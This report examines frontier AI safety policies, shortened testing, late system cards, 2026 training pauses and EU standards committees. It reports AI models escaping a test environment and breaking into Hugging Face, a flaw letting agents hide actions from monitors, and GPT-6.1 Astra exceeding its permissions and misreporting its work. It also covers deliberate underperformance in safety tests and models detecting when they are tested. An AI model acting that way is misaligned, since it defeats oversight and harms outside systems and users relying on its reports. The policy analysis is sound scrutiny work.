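Some of the changes in 2025 made OpenAI's policy stricter or more precise. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category and began studying whether models deliberately underperform in safety tests. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical abilities. The commitment is therefore less firm than it looks, because the company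 would set the conditions for ending its own halt. OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

Commercial pace influenced how OpenAI tests its models. The company said it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Every model covered by the framework now goes through automated tests, while slower studies, such as laboratory work or expert attempts to misuse the model, happen when the advisory group wants more evidence. Release pace may not be the only reason for the change, since automation can make testing more consistent and new training methods were also improving models faster.

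OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It argued that the harm did not meet its definition of severe and that society would have to deal with many of the problems. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing because the need for a wider response does not remove OpenAI's responsibility.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Keeping it might not have prevented the mistake, because the old Critical threshold concerned a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests, which is much more extreme than flattery. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, including election interference. It uses the term "systemic risk", which also appears in the EU's Code of Practice, so regulation may be why OpenAI still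 covers the subject after removing it from its main policy.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. They concluded that it does not guarantee that OpenAI will reduce any risk. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI both writes the standard and decides whether it has met it. An advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

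### Comparing twelve policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies as of December 2025. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it knows the subject well but is not neutral. It looked for nine elements, such as danger thresholds, protection against theft and conditions for halting development. METR does not score the policies, but adding up its findings gives a rough score for each company.

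| Developer | Elements present, out of nine | Missing elements | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | None | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | 9 | None | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | None | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
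| Meta | 9 | None | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks |
| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; drawing out a model's full abilities in tests; timing of tests | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |

These figures do not show that commercial pressure weakens policies. The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside capital, have all nine elements, but so do those of Google DeepMind and Meta, which are backed by large advertising revenues. Even with that shared source of income, Google DeepMind's policy names the most dangers of the five, while Meta's is among the narrowest. Five companies are too few to reveal a pattern, especially when four have the same score.

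The wider group does not show one either. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 also have all nine elements, Amazon has eight, and the start-up Magic has seven. Naver and Nvidia have five each. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, has the fewest, with four. But its policy covers insecure code and illegal discrimination, which a bank using AI to write software or assess loans might care about more than biological weapons. A policy that scores low for managing catastrophic risks is therefore not necessarily worse for deployers.

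Counting a policy's elements also reveals little about their substance. Meta and xAI both get credit for having thresholds, but Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.4 still contains conditions for delaying development. Anthropic could therefore keep its full score even though it has given up its general pledge to pause.

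Policies also differ in how they treat risks that already exist. Google DeepMind's policy, as excerpted by METR, measures the added danger of biological and other weapons against a world without generative AI, so a competitor's careless release would not make Google's model look safer. OpenAI likewise compares its models' biological abilities with the tools available in 2021, but it can relax its safeguards under the clause on rivals. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this test might exclude a danger that a competitor's model had already created.

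Policies are also poor evidence of what companies do. Checking policies for METR's nine elements would not have revealed that Anthropic's tests were three days late or incomplete. The public learned this because Anthropic reported it. Outsiders can, however, check whether companies kept their promise to publish a policy. Sixteen companies made that promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more made it later. METR found only 12 published policies by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 companies had not published one.

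California's 2025 statute has since given some of these promises legal force, so a large developer that ignores its own published framework may be breaking the law. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can revise the Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing those duties. Breaking a promise found only in that policy would probably not violate the statute.

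## Decisions to release, delay or pause

Outsiders rely on press reports, company announcements and the publication dates of safety reports to learn what developers do when safety work would delay a profitable model, because written policies cannot show this. These sources mostly showed rushed releases in 2025, but in 2026 they also showed several costly pauses.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models for dangers. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, a current tester says of the change, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Financial Times story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

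OpenAI's commercial lead was at stake. Sources said the company wanted to release models faster to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

The testers also described less thorough testing. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer can train it further on relevant material (fine-tuning) and then test it. OpenAI had committed to such specialised tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. Some testers also received checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in training. A former employee called this bad practice because the finished product may have abilities that the tested version lacked.

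OpenAI replied that automated tests had saved time and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that no common standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR's public statements partly support the testers. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the models. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before that model's release.

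Automation could explain much of the reduction in testing time, because a computer can run in a day tests that once took people weeks. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, so each may have differed less from the last and needed less testing. But automation does not explain why testers complained of too few resources or why newer models went without fine-tuning tests, and competition explains both more easily.

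Four days after the story, OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework, which made slower tests such as laboratory studies optional. When a journalist at the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shortened testing, a spokesperson pointed to that document. OpenAI may therefore have revised its written rule to match a change it had already made in practice.

### Late and missing safety reports

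Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one, while announcing that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". According to TIME, a short card followed 22 days later, and detailed test results on 28 April. Google had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in August 2025 of breaking this promise.

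Google said it was keeping its commitments and had tested the model before release. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, called the release "experimental" and said the model card would come with the production version. But Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. If a company can call such a release experimental, it can decide for itself when its duty to report begins. Google also gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing it to the public.

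When the results came, they showed "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking, so Google was probably not hiding an alarming discovery. It seems more likely that Google considered the release urgent and thought the report could wait. Google's advertising income could have paid for a delay, so a need for outside capital does not explain the decision, though competition for users might.

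OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1, publishing no system card when it launched the model on 14 April 2025 and promoted its programming ability. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (text reproduced by AllSides, 2025), and OpenAI's reasoning models did outperform it on many tests. The spokesperson's argument is reasonable for catastrophic risk, since a weaker model adds little danger, but a records firm that wants to build on GPT-4.1 still has no system card to consult.

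Some results came out later, when the model was added to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reports that it scored 0.96 at resisting human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On an academic jailbreak test, it scored only 0.23, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. The records firm would have wanted both figures before choosing a model.

xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in a livestream about its benchmark scores. The company was racing OpenAI and Anthropic and had to meet investors' "wild expectations", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). It released the model without a system card, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that nobody outside could tell whether xAI had done any safety training, according to Futurism's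 *Ring The Alarm*. He acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, which had itself released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier.

Growth incentives could explain the Grok 4 release, but xAI may simply care less about disclosure than its rivals do, given that it scored only 14 out of 100 in the transparency index.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of several other services. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained access to outside systems during tests. Over the next three months, three developers slowed training or held back a model.

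| Announced in 2026 | Company | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run | Monitoring and security had to catch up with the models' abilities |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Alignment and security needed improvement |
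| 15 September | Meta | Delayed a model in its Muse series | Safety and security concerns |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions |

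Anthropic described its pause in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made Meta's delay public in remarks that ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety. Work on customer products continued. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If safety staff cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, they now have to pause the activity.

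Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At the rate it was earning in November, OpenAI would take in $15 million in less than three hours. The lost training time probably mattered more, but OpenAI gave no figure for it. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

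OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though its own post lists the attack as one of two developments that made the work more urgent. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, at which the Preparedness Framework requires a halt. This is the clearest case in which a written policy seems to have slowed a developer, but OpenAI let work on Astra continue wherever it met new security requirements that the company had written itself.

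During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted training environments. Some succeeded, and the company fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 23 October, OpenAI explained the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

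The day before, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. It said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

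### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what work it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*.

Much was at stake, because observers had expected a major improvement at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That improvement was also part of the problem. OpenAI had designed the model to keep going when it met an obstacle, and in tests it sometimes went too far, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). In a hospital, such a model might be denied permission to open a patient's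 file, look for another way in, and then leave this out of its report.

OpenAI can train the same base further, so it did not lose everything it had spent on the model. It also had newer products to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, so thezvi suspects that alignment declined despite the similar scores.

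OpenAI had therefore shelved GPT-6.1 partly over how it reported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse in one such respect than the model already on sale. By then OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Commercial pressure may have led OpenAI to lower its standard for release. But GPT-6.1 may also have been much worse than both other models, in which case GPT-6.2 could have met the same standard that GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI did disclose the fault in GPT-6.2, so customers could prepare for it.

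### Whether restraint served growth

A company that cared only about speed would not have stopped training twice and withdrawn a model within a few weeks. But by the summer of 2026, restraint also had commercial value. US lawmakers were calling for new controls after the attack. One proposal was the AI Kill Switch Act, according to a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. At the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it and five other technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

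Both leading developers also needed investors' confidence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI had filed confidentially to do the same, though it later put off its listing until 2027. A second attack on an outside company could have hurt either of them far more than a two-week delay, by driving away customers, prompting lawsuits or persuading Congress to impose longer pauses.

The July attack was new evidence, to OpenAI and to everyone else, that the company's containment had failed. OpenAI would have paused that summer whether it was worried about its models or its reputation, so the timing doesn't show which concern led to the pause.

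The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is more informative, because OpenAI's own tests prompted it rather than an accident involving that model. But the model's faults would also have put off customers, since a business will not keep paying for an agent that exceeds its permissions and misdescribes its work. Askell and colleagues argued that markets reward safety when buyers can see what goes wrong, and buyers would soon have seen these faults. The decision is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that served every customer well but could help someone make a pathogen.

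The pauses were also short. A company with large bills can survive two weeks without some of its training, especially if it keeps selling its products. OpenAI's revenue did stall in the autumn, but this seems to have been mainly because of GPT-6.2's weak reception. No developer has yet shown what it would do if safety required it to pause for six months while its rivals continued.

### Slowing down alone

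Many people in the industry doubt that any company could do that. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which leading safety experts signed after the July attack, called for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development, as Forlini reports. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that companies as well as countries needed tools to coordinate their pace.

Anthropic's Amodei made the same case on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI summarised its three steps in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*:

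1. Outside evaluators work inside AI companies.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it advances.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Evaluators take up relatively little of a developer's time, so one company can admit them without falling far behind. Neither company promised to slow down for long by itself, which is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its written pledge to pause and with the race model, in which a close follower limits how careful the leader can be.

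These statements are good evidence of what insiders say they believe, but the speakers' interests differ. Employees who own shares could lose money if their company slowed down, which makes their letter harder to dismiss as self-interested. A chief executive whose company is ahead might gain from a coordinated slowdown, because it would give rivals less chance to catch up. Elon Musk's response that "Dario is right" fits that pattern less well, because he runs xAI, which competes with both companies.

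Zuckerberg disagreed three days after the essay appeared, suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together and citing Meta's own delay of a Muse model. If each company holds back its own unsafe models, coordination may be unnecessary. This argument is strongest for faults that a developer can find and fix before release, and weaker if fixes take so long that a less careful competitor wins the customers. Zuckerberg also has a commercial reason to object, since a general slowdown could make it harder for Meta to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic.

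Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told CNBC that safety has to be an engineering problem because otherwise "it's not solvable". Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so it would lose sales in a long slowdown. OpenAI's repairs in September lend his view some support, because engineers found specific holes and closed them. But Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, warns in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. If Chan is right, each round of repairs will last only until the next more capable model, which strengthens the case for developers to slow down together.

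### Decisions that outsiders never see

Leaks and announcements are a biased sample of developers' decisions. Companies have good reason to announce delays that make them look responsible, and unhappy employees to leak stories about haste. Few people would report a safety review that added a week, or a rushed test that missed nothing important.

Suppose a developer makes 100 release decisions, delaying 10 models for safety and rushing the tests on 20. It announces five of the delays, and employees leak two of the rushed tests. The public then hears about more delays than rushed tests, although rushed tests were twice as common. A developer that announces few delays and whose employees leak often could give the opposite impression.

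Outside testers see more than the public, but they have reason to keep quiet. Companies give them access voluntarily, so, as Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers nevertheless told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several also had to share one connection with a usage cap, which they reached before they could finish large tests. Short testing evidently continued after the stories of 2025, and the pauses that began weeks after the testers spoke do not show that it has stopped.

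Safety reports provide more complete evidence, because anyone can list every major release and check when its report appeared. The late or missing reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 became well known because journalists noticed them, but such cases are common, whatever the reasons. Only four of the 13 companies in the transparency index had published risk results at release.

A full list of releases would omit some of the most important decisions, such as whether to continue or stop a training run. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that the decision whether to release a model is no longer the main safeguard against harm, because a misaligned model can do damage during training or testing. The July attack happened at that stage. Decisions about training runs have no public date, so outsiders usually learn of them only if the developer, an employee or a victim speaks up.

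## Who takes part in setting standards

A developer can decide alone when to release a model, but a European standard requires experts to agree on the text and national bodies to vote on it, and the European Commission can reject it. Many of the experts work for technology companies, so campaigners suspect that the industry is writing its own rules. Testing that suspicion requires knowing who sits on the committees and whether the companies there get what they want.

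### From a request to a legal standard

The AI Act does not tell a records firm how many patient files to test before it sells to a hospital, so harmonised standards are meant to fill in such details. The European Commission described how they come about in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission requests a standard. It sent its first request on AI to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023, and amended it in 2025 after the AI Act had passed.
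2. Experts draft the text in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, appoint the experts. Commission officials attend without a vote and explain what the law requires.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the finished draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body.
4. The national bodies vote. If the standard passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify it.
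5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. Its checklist covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible.
6. If the standard passes this check, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins.

Member states and the European Parliament can object even after the last step, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". A firm may ignore a harmonised standard and prove its compliance in another way, but this is harder, and few are likely to do it.

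The work has run late. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. A year later the Commission still had not cited any AI standard. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it has since cited the first, EN 18286, which covers quality management. A firm that follows EN 18286 must show by other means that it meets the duties on accuracy or human oversight.

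### Who has to follow them

The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, which include many used in schools, workplaces, courts and critical infrastructure. The main duties fall on the company that puts such a system on the market. If the discharge-summary software counts as high-risk, the standards apply to the records firm. They apply to the developer of the underlying model only if it sells a high-risk system itself. The standards will therefore bind many firms that build on frontier models more than they bind the models' developers.

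Frontier developers still have an interest in what the standards contain. Suppose a standard required the records firm to measure how often its product confuses drug names, and to repeat the test whenever the model changes. The firm would then press its supplier for advance notice of changes. A standard that only required a written procedure for dealing with suppliers would put much less pressure on the supplier. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the creator gains from strict rules that apply only to the specialist. In a real supply chain, a strict rule for the specialist can also lead to more demands on the creator, so a developer might prefer light duties for its customers.

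### Two counts of one committee

For *Bias baked in*, published in early 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks business lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for members of JTC 21 and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. The European Commission later cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, that gives nearly the opposite impression of who takes part.

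| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire cited by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Search of public profiles and posts | Answers from JTC 21 experts |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% (54 company staff and 24 consultants) | No separate figure |
| Academics and think tanks | 16% (23 people) | Part of the majority below |
| Civil society | 9% (13 people) | Part of the majority below |
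| Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together | No combined figure | More than half |

Much of the difference could come from how consultants were classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with industry because large companies are among their likely clients. Company employees alone make up 38% of its list of 143 people. If the questionnaire let consultants describe themselves as independent, the same list could support either claim. Consultants, academics and campaigners together account for 60 people, or 42%. Another 29 people are neither in these groups nor company employees, and if just 12 of them were officials or independents, the Commission would have its majority.

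Both counts may also be unrepresentative. The Commission had put the number of experts at more than 200, so the search missed at least 50 of them, and people who mention their committee work on LinkedIn may differ from those who don't. The questionnaire has a similar weakness if people who care about inclusiveness were more likely to answer it. For example, if 110 of 200 experts work for industry, and 30% of them reply compared with 50% of the others, industry accounts for 33 of the 78 answers, or 42%, despite making up 55% of the experts.

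The Commission's position has shifted since January 2025, when it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Membership could have changed after that, but the Commission gave the Ombudsman no response rate for its questionnaire, and outsiders cannot open the platform that holds the results. The campaigners published their method, including its limits, which makes their figure easier to assess, though not necessarily more accurate.

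The campaigners' list included four current Microsoft employees, four from IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. The investigation named nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, the frontier developers that depend most on outside capital, although a consultant might have represented one of them without declaring it. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, such as Philips. The need to pay for large computing contracts therefore explains little about who joined this committee. Experience probably explains more, because established multinationals have taken part in standards work for decades.

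### Why affiliations are secret

CEN and CENELEC could settle the dispute by publishing who employs each expert, but they do not. Their online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no other record.

A code of conduct also restricts what members can reveal. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a promise not to disclose other participants' identity or affiliation. The Commission's longer quotation shows a narrower rule, which applies when members use information that is not in the official minutes and allows them to name people who consent. Some members evidently read it more broadly. One person from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules prevented them from even discussing who was on the committee. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

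Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. It relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in 2016 and found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them in 2024.

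The European Commission answered that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. It added that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. It also rejected adopting the stricter rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude companies that make AI systems.

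That is a good reason not to copy the rule on conflicts, but it doesn't justify hiding where experts work, since they can name their employers and remain on the committee. National bodies in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands already publish who sits on their AI committees, and large companies still take part.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), the public page for case 1974/2025/MIK. Seven months later she wrote to the Commission's president. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee, but said that important questions about transparency remained. The court had not decided whether the public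 interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

In the inquiry's latest step, on 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act.

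### What a seat is worth

Committee members have different powers, so even a complete list of them would not show who shapes a standard. National bodies hold the votes, and each decides its position in its own committee. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry made up more than half of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 Dutch members. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

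Multinationals can join the national body in every country where they have an office. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries express very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, but may have helped to form it.

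EU law lets four groups take part in the process without a vote. They represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, and the EU helps to fund them. The European Commission says it gives the consumer group an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but this money covers all their standards work, not just AI. The consumer group has experts in every JTC 21 working group. The small firms' organisation convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so it may have more influence than its lack of a vote suggests.

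None of the four groups specifically represents hospitals or banks as buyers of AI. The small firms' organisation may represent the records firm, but a hospital could want stricter testing than its supplier does. A hospital that wants to take part directly would have to join a national body and pay someone to do the work.

Setting standards can be demanding. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work closely and at most five did the writing. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a draft often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it, and if others build on it, the company will have less to change when the standard takes effect.

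These accounts come from just over ten interviews, several of them anonymous, conducted by a group that campaigns against corporate influence. But Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, confirmed parts of them on the record. He said large corporations typically had more resources than non-profit groups, and that many participants "prefer standards that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements".

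The Commission defends industry's central role, arguing that turning legal duties into specifications requires highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies will be the main users of the resulting standards. A committee without such people might require proof that a model will never omit an allergy, which no finite test could provide. The records firm might then ignore the standard or withdraw its product. Academics can supply some of the missing knowledge, but people who maintain commercial products know more about how they fail in daily use. This expertise is a good reason to give companies seats, but it does not show that companies need a majority or that their representatives' affiliations should be secret.

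### The dispute over quality management

The dispute over the standard for the AI Act's quality management duty is one test of what companies gain from taking part. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and Anthropic is certified under it. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the duty. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also the JTC 21 editor on the subject.

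The companies did not get the international standard adopted unchanged. Other experts objected that it covered an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act covers products. It also defined risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international definition, the records firm could have weighed the danger to a patient against its lost profit. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to review it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The first standard the Commission cited was the European one on quality management.

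The companies may still have gained from the dispute, which held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of the campaigners' sources suspected that large companies wanted delay, which hurts small firms more because they have fewer lawyers to work out what the law requires. But multinationals also had an ordinary reason to prefer the international standard, since following one set of rules costs less than following two, even if both are equally strict.

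Companies had more influence over the texts that the European experts started from. By late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international standards, and six of the editors worked for companies. The European experts could rewrite the text, but someone had to notice each problem and argue for the change.

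### Evidence sent to American regulators

US federal agencies collect opinions more openly, since they generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before deciding. A company might gain influence over an agency by supplying more information, or more technical information, than anyone else can. Scholars call this information capture.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They discarded very short comments and mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining comments. The method performed fairly well when tested on about 100 comments that they had marked up by hand.

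Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers adjusted for length when comparing commenters. The table applies their ratios to their estimate for a business comment of typical length. The last two columns show how often each group cited research articles and legal sources compared with businesses.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
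| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 times | 3.3 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 times | 1.2 times |

Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. Chance could explain a few of the smaller differences, such as that between businesses and trade associations in citing research articles, but not the overall gap. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that the results give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

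The researchers found no reliable difference in how often businesses and other organisations cited their own work, though they had also expected businesses to do so more. Thirty-eight organisations, ten of them businesses, made more than half of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research papers, however, 64% of those papers had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

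The study counts citations, which are only part of the information a regulator receives. A developer can describe its own test results without citing anything, and the researchers left out reports attached to comments. Comparing comments of equal length also removes any advantage that a company with a large policy staff may gain by writing more. Trade associations, which may supply information on companies' behalf, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so the figures for businesses alone could understate what industry supplied. The business group includes companies of every kind, and frontier developers may behave differently from the rest.

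A well-documented comment may also have no effect on a rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may acknowledge a comment mainly to defend the rule in court. Other research has found that businesses disproportionately influence final rules. Both findings could be true if agencies respond more to a commenter's resources or political influence than to the evidence it cites.

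### Influence before anyone drafts a rule

Companies can affect a rule before there is a committee to join or a proposal to comment on. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned the industry's social status, and seven its influence over the media. The counts show which channels these experts think companies use, but not how often companies succeed.

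Yew and Judge (2025) describe one form of agenda-setting in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, they argue that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI firms. For example, a legislature might be considering compulsory outside audits when a developer publishes a safety benchmark, reports a good score and proposes that the industry adopt the test voluntarily. Officials may then debate what score is good enough instead of who should check the developer.

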